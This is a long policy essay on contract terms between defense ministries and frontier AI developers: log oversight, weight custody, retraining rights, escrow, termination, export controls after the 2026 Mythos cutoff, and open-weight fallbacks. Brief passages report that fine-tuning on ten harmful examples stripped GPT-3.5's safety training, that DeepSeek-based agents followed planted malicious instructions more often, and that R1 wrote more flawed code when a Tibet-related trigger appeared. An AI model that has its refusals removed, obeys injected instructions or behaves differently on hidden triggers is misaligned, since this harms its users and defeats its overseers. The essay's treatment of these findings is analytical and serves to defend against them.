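Agencies want to keep their logs private, while developers want evidence that nobody is breaking the usage terms. A random sample of the logs would hardly help the developer. If ten prompts in every million break the rules, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. A better clause would let the developer's cleared staff read the exchanges the filters flag, and give colleagues without clearances a monthly count of those exchanges by category. The agency would store the complete logs for a year in case of a dispute.

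The parties should write down any access the developer already has in practice. In *A Tale of Three Contracts* (March 2026), thezvi wrote that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries to Claude Gov, but didn't know whether the contract guaranteed this or the Pentagon merely allowed it. Sworn evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit, which is more reliable, later showed that the company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Vague wording can also undermine an oversight clause. According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon escape the commitment.

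The agency and the developer should tell each other about a suspected theft of weights within 24 hours, even before they are sure, rather than wait for a monthly report. A standard defense clause gives contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain military information, but in that time a thief could copy more than 3 terabytes over a line of 100 megabits per second. The clause also doesn't require the agency to tell the developer anything, so the contract must add that duty. The developer should also have to report serious misbehavior by the same model elsewhere. The agency will want to leave operational details out of its reports, and the developer will want the agency to keep the developer's reports from competitors.

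OpenAI's contract provides for engineers on site, who can help with all of this, but the visible text leaves some practical questions open. An agency should ask for a minimum number of engineers, such as two per site, and six months' notice before the company withdraws them. The agency's own staff should restart the system twice a year without the engineers' help. The developer will want a ban on its employees choosing targets or operating weapons, because under the laws of war civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities.

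### Who may retrain the model

In its August 2025 guidance on intellectual property in AI programs, the Pentagon tells officials to plan how they will secure rights to weights and training data if a program will retrain models or move them between platforms. Trope counted nine references to retraining in the fifteen-page document. The guidance also lists "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock" as a possible goal.

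It draws on long experience with aircraft. In a 2006 report that Trope quotes, the Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force lacked the technical data rights it needed to set up its own maintenance for the C-17 transport plane. Some suppliers refused to provide the data. The office warned that the Pentagon has the most bargaining power early in a purchase, before it depends on the seller.

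AI developers have an extra reason to refuse access to their models' weights. According to the guidance, access to weights determines the "ability to modify the model's behavior". Trope worries that the Pentagon could retrain a model for uses the developer didn't agree to. Removing a model's refusals can take very little retraining. In 2023, researchers undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples.

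A workable clause would let the agency train adapters but not change the main weights. The agency would own its data and the adapters, while the developer would keep the base model. Each adapter would have to pass the contract's refusal tests before use, and the limits on use would also apply to the adapted model. The developer would need written permission to train commercial models on the agency's data. The clause needs to state this because, under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon's datasets and briefings are expected to "inform development / release of technologies", which a company might read broadly.

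### Price and reserved capacity

The announced ceilings of these contracts are far above what the government has committed to spend. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced a ceiling of $200 million for each developer. By the end of March 2026 it had obligated about $2 million to OpenAI, or 1% of the ceiling, according to the procurement record in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. When it extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, it raised the award by one dollar. Anthropic's agreement also started at about $2 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*. Classified work may have other funding, but obligations this small give a developer little reason to staff a long-term program.

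Charging by the token is awkward on an isolated network because the developer can't measure usage. A fixed annual fee plus a payment for each accepted version would be simpler, and would reward the developer for keeping the model current. American agencies usually can't commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, so a five-year deal often consists of one firm year and four option years. The developer could ask for a cancellation payment that covers its unrecovered costs and shrinks each year.

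An agency that owns its chips controls its capacity, but one that rents them should reserve enough for its urgent work and forbid the operator to lend those chips to other customers in a crisis. It may also want an option on more chips at a fixed price, though the operator will charge for keeping them available.

### Who pays for theft or failure

Stolen weights could cost a developer far more than it earns from the contract. Federal agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to commit money they don't have. A 1958 law allows an exception for unusually hazardous defense work, which the government has used to cover nuclear risks. Using it to cover the theft of model weights would be new and would probably need high-level approval.

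A more realistic clause would have the agency pay a fixed sum if its breach of the custody rules led to a theft. It could also let the developer stop sending new versions until a cleared expert confirmed that the agency had fixed the weakness. For a developer with a valuable next model, this right may be worth more than the money.

A wrong answer from the model could also cause great harm, but no developer will accept unlimited liability for what a commander does with that answer. Under a standard procurement clause for expensive equipment, the contractor generally doesn't have to pay if a defect damages government property after the government has accepted the equipment. A similar rule would suit AI, with exceptions for sabotage and for hiding a known fault. The developer would still have to correct the model and refund part of its fee. The liability terms in the Pentagon's contracts for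 classified AI aren't public.

### What escrow can and can't do

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. If the bankrupt supplier's estate rejects the contract, American bankruptcy law lets the customer keep its license and its rights under a related agreement such as escrow.

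An agency that runs the model in its own data center already has the weights but may lack the source code of the serving software, which splits the model across chips and handles thousands of requests at once. Engineers write much of this software for one generation of chips. Without the source code, the agency might be unable to move the model to newer hardware or repair a security flaw. The deposit should include that code, the tools for building it, the filters, the test results and instructions for running everything.

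The deposit could still be useless if nobody tests it. Once a year, a cleared team from outside the developer should install everything on empty machines and check whether the model gives the expected answers. If the team needs to call the developer for help, the developer should add the missing information to the deposit.

Even a perfect deposit can't replace the people who made the model or include versions that don't exist yet. If the developer deposits each new version as it appears, the agency would have the latest one when the relationship ends, but that version would then become outdated. Even with the training recipe and data, the agency couldn't produce a successor without enormous computing power and a research staff.

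Developers will worry most about what triggers the release of their source code from escrow. If a government could declare a supplier a security risk and then collect its code, escrow would become a form of confiscation. The contract should limit the triggers to insolvency, the end of support and repeated failure to deliver, and state that the government's own decision to exclude the company is not a trigger. No escrow clause is publicly known in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

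### When the contract ends

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government violated the terms. Under the ordinary disputes clause, a company would usually have to keep working during such a dispute. OpenAI's rights depend on the unpublished text of its agreement. If OpenAI could stop its filters at once, soldiers might lose the model during an operation, but if it had to continue for a year, the government could keep breaking the terms.

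A compromise would let the developer stop the disputed use quickly but end the agency's other uses only slowly. The agency would suspend the disputed use within days while a cleared arbitrator examined the complaint. If the contract ended, the agency could run the last accepted version for another 24 months. For the first six months, the developer would provide security fixes and answer questions, at the agency's expense. The limits on use would stay in force as long as the agency ran the model.

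A developer with moral objections would have to let its model serve a customer it no longer trusts, and the government would have to obey limits set by a company it had dropped. But a developer that can't withdraw suddenly is a safer supplier and may win contracts for that reason.

No public contract gives an agency the right to run a frontier model for two years after a break with the developer, but there are partial precedents. A standard clause for essential services requires contractors to help with a handover for up to 90 days after a contract expires, if the government asks. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic offered to help.

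The government can also end a contract without trying to ruin the supplier. In 1991 the Pentagon canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft because its builders, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, had failed to perform. The lawsuit lasted until 2014, but the Pentagon kept buying other aircraft from these companies. Google stopped seeking work on Project Maven after employees protested, and later won other defense and intelligence contracts. But in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations warned the D.C. Circuit that companies will reconsider whether government work "is worth the business risk" if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply chain designation. A panel of that court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026, so the risk remains unless the full court reverses the decision.

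### Buying from several developers instead

An agency that can switch to another developer's model has less need for strong promises from its current developer. Vincent reported that Emil Michael wants several models partly because the leading developer may change from month to month. Hegseth's strategy also requires modular interfaces that let outside companies connect new components without the main contractor's help.

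Using several vendors can make supply much more secure, but most of the gain comes from the second vendor. Suppose each vendor independently has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and there is a 1% chance of an event that removes all of them, such as a new law. An agency with one vendor then has about a 6% chance of losing its model. With two vendors, the chance of losing both is about 1.2%, and with three, the chance of losing all of them is about 1%. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the vendors share some risks.

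Each vendor also adds work. If three developers each release three models a year and each model takes six weeks to test, evaluators face 54 weeks of work, more than a single team can do in a year. Connecting three models directly to 40 software tools takes 120 connections. A common interface reduces this to 43, but staff must still check all 120 combinations, because instructions that work with one model may fail with another. If six copies of each developer's weights are stored, there are also 18 sets to guard.

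Competition gives an agency a better price and a way out of a dispute, but it doesn't ensure that the replacement will be as good for a particular job or that the switch will be quick. Two vendors and ordinary contracts are probably enough for office work. For a system that helps command forces, an agency should have two vendors and also insist on the right to keep running the last version, because a war might start before the switch is complete.

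The table marks a term as "documented" only if a released contract or official record shows it. "Partly" means a policy, standard clause or company's account supports some of the wording.

| Term | Workable wording | Real or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Each side briefs the other on models, missions and plans | Documented in all four 2025 agreements |
| Risk forecasting | The developer predicts dangers of coming models in a form others can check | Forecasting documented; checks proposed |
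| Custody of weights | Listed machines only, six stored copies, consent for moves | Proposed |
| New versions | Delivery in 10 days, use within 30 | Partly: the 30-day goal is Pentagon policy |
| Acceptance and rollback | An agreed pass mark; the old version stays ready for 90 days | Partly: the Pentagon tests each Claude model |
| Logs | Cleared developer staff read flagged exchanges; others get monthly counts | Proposed; OpenAI's "System Oversight" text is secret |
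| Incidents | Each side reports suspected theft within 24 hours | Partly: contractors have a 72-hour rule |
| Engineers on site | Two per site, six months' notice of withdrawal | Placement documented for OpenAI; numbers proposed |
| Retraining and data | The agency owns its data and adapters; the developer owns the base model | Partly: Pentagon guidance covers retraining rights |
| Liability | A fixed payment for theft; limited liability for failures | Partly: a standard clause limits liability for defects |
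| Price | An annual fee, a payment per accepted version, a cancellation payment | Proposed; ceilings and obligated sums are documented |
| Reserved capacity | Chips that the operator can't lend to others in a crisis | Proposed |
| Escrow | Serving code and each new version, with a yearly trial | Proposed |
| Termination by the developer | The disputed use stops in days, the rest slowly | Partly: OpenAI says it can terminate for a breach |
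| Transition | Six months of paid help | Partly: a standard clause gives up to 90 days |
| Last version | The agency may run it for 24 months under the same limits | Proposed |
| Second vendor | Another developer's model, tested and in regular use | Several vendors documented; readiness terms proposed |

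## Contracts when the developer is foreign

Most of these terms work only if the developer is free to keep its promises. A British or Polish defense ministry that signs them with an American company can't count on that, because the US government isn't a party to the contract and can forbid the company to perform it. The government can refuse an export license, order the company to cut off a running service, or use the Defense Production Act to put American orders first. A company that breaks a contract owes damages, but one that willfully defies an export order risks criminal prosecution, so it will almost certainly obey the order and argue about the damages later.

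### What American law now allows

The United States no longer has a standing license requirement specifically for the weights of closed models, though it had one on paper until November 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category, 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Training Grok 4 took about five times that many. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. It also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

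In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule remained law, as GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). For the 18 months before the repeal, a developer that sent such weights abroad without a license would have been relying on the government's promise not to enforce the rule. The Commerce Department repealed it on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also removed Category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

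The November rule tightened chip controls, so a defense ministry in Singapore or Brazil now needs a license for advanced AI chips. No rule specifically requires one for model weights, but older restrictions may still apply to some. For example, a model built specially for military use could fall under the arms-export rules, and one trained on American secrets would need the US government's permission to leave the country.

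The repeal gives a foreign ministry little security, because the Commerce Department can also restrict a single company by private letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This included access by any foreigner anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often uses these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one this broadly.

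The letter's legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department also took the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

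These objections would help a ministry that holds its own copy of the weights much less than they help an online customer. Sending files to another country is an export in the ordinary sense, and the 2025 rule had already treated weights as something the department could control. The June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country. Under a similar letter, a ministry that wanted to transfer its copy to a new contractor might need American permission even if its contract allowed the transfer.

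### How allies got access to Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers after receiving the letter because it couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and said other public models could find the same minor flaws.

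Until then, allies had been gaining access to Mythos. In early June, Anthropic widened access to 150 organizations around the world, Tom's Hardware reported, and the European Union reached an agreement for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Mythos 5. ENISA lost that access within days. Some companies that had tested the earlier preview version, including Cisco, kept access to it, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

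On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and Fable returned the next day. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos until September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic or Washington caused the extra ten-week delay. A ministry should therefore not expect its supply to resume the day a ban ends.

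BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the EU's negotiations for access to the model took five months in all. If a defense ministry had to negotiate that long over every version and then spend six months on testing and approval, it would put each model into service 11 months after release. If the developer released a new version every four months, the ministry's newest model in service would always be between 11 and 15 months old.

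Governments can also limit access without issuing an order. On June 26 another American developer released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to Mayer Brown. A contract clause that protects the buyer only against a "binding legal order" would not cover such a request. The clause should also cover official requests, and treat compliance with one as the developer's own choice.

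The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step toward normalizing cutoffs of foreign services. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts urged Washington to lift the restrictions. The interruption lasted only 18 days and affected models that most customers reached over the internet. A copy installed in an air-gapped data center would have kept running, but the ministry couldn't have received a new version or, strictly speaking, shown the model to one of the developer's foreign engineers.

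### Nimbus and the Microsoft cutoff

Israel has tried to write a contract that prevents foreign suppliers from withdrawing. In 2021 it hired Google and Amazon to supply cloud services under Project Nimbus, a deal worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract forbids both companies from suspending Israel's service or restricting how its agencies use it, even if that use breaks the companies' standard terms. The contract reportedly imposes financial penalties for violations. According to the report, Israeli officials feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to withdraw.

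The three outlets also described a coded warning system. If a foreign court made a company hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company was to pay Israel a sum based on that country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations. Google had earlier said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on restrictions. The full contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to its wording.

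No such clause prevented Microsoft from cutting off part of its service to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On August 6, 2025, the same three outlets reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content, and that its own business records supported parts of the reporting.

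| | Nimbus | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's right to stop service | Reportedly none, even for a breach of its standard terms | Allowed under its standard terms |
| Evidence of how the customer uses the service | Of little use to the company, since it reportedly can't act on it | Press reports, then the company's business records |
| Known test of the terms | None | Partial cutoff seven weeks after the first report |
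| Protection against a US government order | Money at most | None |

The Microsoft case shows that a company may drop a military customer without an order from its government. A Nimbus-style clause is meant to prevent this. It probably works fairly well in Israel, because Google and Amazon have staff, data centers and revenue there that an Israeli court could reach. The clause can't make either company disobey the US government, and nobody has tested it yet.

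Unit 8200 also had an easier problem than a ministry would have if it lost access to a frontier model. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its recordings off Microsoft's European servers within days of the August report, and an Israeli official said the cutoff did not harm operations. A customer can move its own data to another cloud company, but after a cutoff it can keep running a developer's model only if it already has a copy of the weights and the right to keep using them.

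The same clause is a serious risk for developers. A company bound by the reported Nimbus terms could learn from a newspaper that its model was helping to commit crimes and have no contractual right to stop supplying it. Many developers would refuse such terms, and the Guardian's sources said Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because the company rejected some of Israel's demands. A ministry will find more willing suppliers if it asks for limits on sudden withdrawal instead of a total ban on withdrawal.

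### What a workable package would contain

Only the US government can promise that it won't block an export, so the package has to start with an agreement between the two governments. It could be a single license covering the named sites, every later version of a model family for five years, moves between those sites, and the host country's cleared citizens. Washington would promise 180 days' notice before ending the license, except after a proven theft, and agree that the ministry could keep using versions it already had.

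Parts of this have precedents. Since 2024 the United States has let Australia and Britain receive many defense goods without individual licenses, except for a list of sensitive technologies. In July 2026 it gave G42, an Emirati AI company, license-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Even the repealed AI Diffusion Rule let most countries raise their limits on chips by reaching an understanding with the US government, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

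The Pentagon has nonbinding "security of supply" arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Britain, under which it can help an ally's defense order get the same priority as an American one. Nobody seems to have used one for an AI model. An ally could ask to extend its arrangement to the chips and engineers its data center depends on.

The ministry's contract with the developer would then give the ministry a licensed copy of the weights, stored in its own country, with decryption keys that its officials hold. This is the most valuable part of the package because it is the only part that doesn't depend on what anyone does after the dispute begins. The license should state that it survives an export ban. Otherwise the developer might have to declare the copy unlicensed to satisfy its own government.

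The promise of later versions is the weakest part of the contract, since each version is a new export. A reasonable clause would require the developer to deliver each version to the ministry within 30 days of delivering it to American agencies, apply for any license it needs, and refund part of the fee if it can't deliver. The developer can't honestly promise more. The parties also have to specify whether the clause covers restricted models such as Mythos. The US government will be least willing to approve the export of these models, which a ministry that defends networks will want most.

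The developer would need to inspect the site, and its government would probably want to take part. Under the Pentagon's Golden Sentry program, American officials already visit foreign bases to check the serial numbers and storage of sensitive weapons such as portable anti-aircraft missiles. Inspectors could count encrypted copies of the weights in a similar way. But files are easier to copy than missiles, so inspectors would also have to check the access records and the hardware that limits outgoing data.

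The two sides could send disputes to arbitrators with security clearances, in a neutral country such as Switzerland. Courts in more than 170 countries recognize arbitration awards under a 1958 convention. Arbitrators couldn't make the US government issue an export license, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce an award that required an illegal export. But they could decide whether the developer was forced to stop providing support, and order it to pay damages if it wasn't. Such awards take months, so a ministry should ask for an emergency ruling, issued within a few days, on whether the developer must keep providing support in the meantime.

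Promises to fight a suspension order in court, like those from Microsoft and AWS, are worth having, but a court challenge helps only if a judge quickly puts the order on hold or the ministry can manage without the supplier in the meantime. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but still switched off its models immediately.

An any-lawful-use clause in a foreign contract also has to specify whose law counts. The ministry will want its own country's law to apply, and the developer may want American law as well, since it remains subject to American sanctions wherever its model runs. If the contract names both, an operation that is legal in the hosting state could still breach it.

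### What the developer and Washington would want in return

Protection against theft would come first. If, for illustration, each foreign site had a 1% chance a year of losing the weights, ten sites would bring the chance of at least one theft to almost 10% a year. This increase in risk explains why the US government might agree to two or three sites in close allies but refuse a general policy of allowing them. It could require the bandwidth limits, two-person rules and staff vetting in the draft SL5 standard, and allow delivery of each new model version only after the site passes an inspection.

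The developer would also want the hosting state to give up some of its legal powers. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give the authorities access to encrypted cloud backups, and American officials protested. An AI developer would want a promise that no ministry or court in the hosting state would use a similar order to obtain its weights or force it to alter its model. It would also want bans on distilling the model into a domestic one, passing it to third countries, and giving Chinese suppliers access to it.

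Brookings warns that a host could use American companies' dependence on local sites as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. That risk is small for a hall that serves one foreign ministry, because losing the hall would take away little of the developer's own capacity. The risk of physical attack is harder to reduce by agreement, because an ally that promises air defenses can't guarantee that they will stop every drone. The contract should therefore allow staff to erase the decryption keys if an attack might let an enemy capture the hardware.

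Allies have some bargaining power. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply important parts of the chip industry, as the German Marshall Fund points out, and Washington needs their help to keep advanced chips from China. The Fund proposes a standing transatlantic group to settle disputes over access to frontier AI. The group could help if it met before an order took effect, but its members would still need a rule requiring Washington to wait.

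### Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Britain has signed more public documents with American developers than most allies, but they don't contain this package. Its February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers using AI in public services and working with Britain's AI Security Institute. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI adds possible investment in computing and more sharing of technical information. Both create no legal obligations and leave purchases for later.

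Google's agreements are slightly more concrete. In July 2025 Google Cloud agreed to help replace outdated government computer systems and train civil servants. In December Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its AI tools for science. That promise comes closest to a commitment to supply AI in any of these documents, but it concerns research tools and isn't binding. None of the four documents provides for a copy of frontier model weights in Britain, delivery of later versions, or continued service after an American order to stop it.

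The June cutoff showed that such documents do not guarantee access in a crisis. Britain had a memorandum with Anthropic, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost Fable and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes the resulting concern about Britain's reliance on American technology. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that British and American officials were discussing how to restore access, so Britain's relationship with Washington may have mattered more than anything it had signed with the company.

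Nonbinding agreements between governments are fragile too. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI in September 2025, but by December the United States had paused it over unrelated trade disagreements. The Ministry of Defence's contract for Google's air-gapped cloud is binding, so it is more likely to contain real guarantees. But its text isn't public, and the announcement didn't cover what would happen after an American export ban.

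### France and its domestic developer

France can avoid much of this problem because it has a domestic developer, Mistral. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced a framework agreement under which the armed forces, the ministry's departments and related bodies such as the atomic energy commission can use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. The announcement did not include a price or terms on new versions or continuity.

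Those missing terms matter less than they would with an American supplier. France can regulate Mistral, block a foreign takeover and, in an emergency, requisition what it needs. The US government can't order Mistral to stop serving the French army, although it could stop exports of the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by extending American control to some large closed models that foreigners made with American technology. Its repeal in November 2026 removed that threat for now.

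France gives up performance. Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American and Chinese ones, and it has far less computing power than the leading developers. A smaller country would find it even harder to build its own models. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects training models from scratch, all below the frontier. South Korea's A.X K1, one of the largest, has 33 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/250 as many as Grok 4's.

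Security services have started to accept domestic products for sensitive work. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June 2026 that it would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed vendors. These products are data-analysis systems, and a national company can compete more easily in that market than in frontier AI.

### Open-weight models and the capability gap

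A state without a domestic developer like Mistral can download an open-weight model. No foreign company or government can switch off the downloaded copy, and the ministry can adapt it within the terms of the license. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose their starting point had used Meta's Llama, an American open-weight family. Models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba were the next most used. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so a ministry that wants the strongest fallback has to consider using a rival power's model to process its secrets.

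An air gap stops a Chinese model from sending secrets to China, but the model could still mislead or fail its users, by accident or design. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they were given. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. Both organizations are American, and the models they tested are no longer current. A ministry should still run the same kinds of test on any newer model, though they may miss a hidden trigger.

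Using a Chinese model would also cause political problems. Washington has considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, and might refuse to connect its intelligence systems to a network that runs Chinese AI. A Chinese company could stop publishing the weights of later versions, by choice or because Beijing told it to. Korea's A.X K1 would be politically easier for an American ally, and its license permits free use and modification, but it is a weaker model.

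Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Later that year, the German Marshall Fund wrote that the best Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The gap is therefore widest for the models that the US government is most likely to restrict.

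Supply delays can cancel much of the American lead. If an open-weight model is seven months behind and takes six months to approve, the ministry will be using abilities that American developers first offered 13 to 17 months earlier. If a closed American model needs five months of export talks as well as the six months of approval, its abilities will be 11 to 15 months old, an advantage of two months. Without the export talks, the advantage would be the full seven months.

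Seven months probably makes little difference for translation, transcription, searching archives and summarizing reports, because an analyst who checks the result can accept a slightly worse draft. It makes a big difference when an agent has to complete many steps without help, because a small drop in accuracy at each step can make the agent unusable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without an error in about 61% of attempts, but at 98% it will do so in only about 36%.

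The gap matters most in cyber defense, where an opponent with a better model can find flaws in the ministry's software before the ministry does. No domestic or open-weight model yet seems to be a full substitute for Mythos for this work. A ministry could reasonably use a model that nobody can take away for translation, and bargain with Washington only over the few jobs that need the strongest model.
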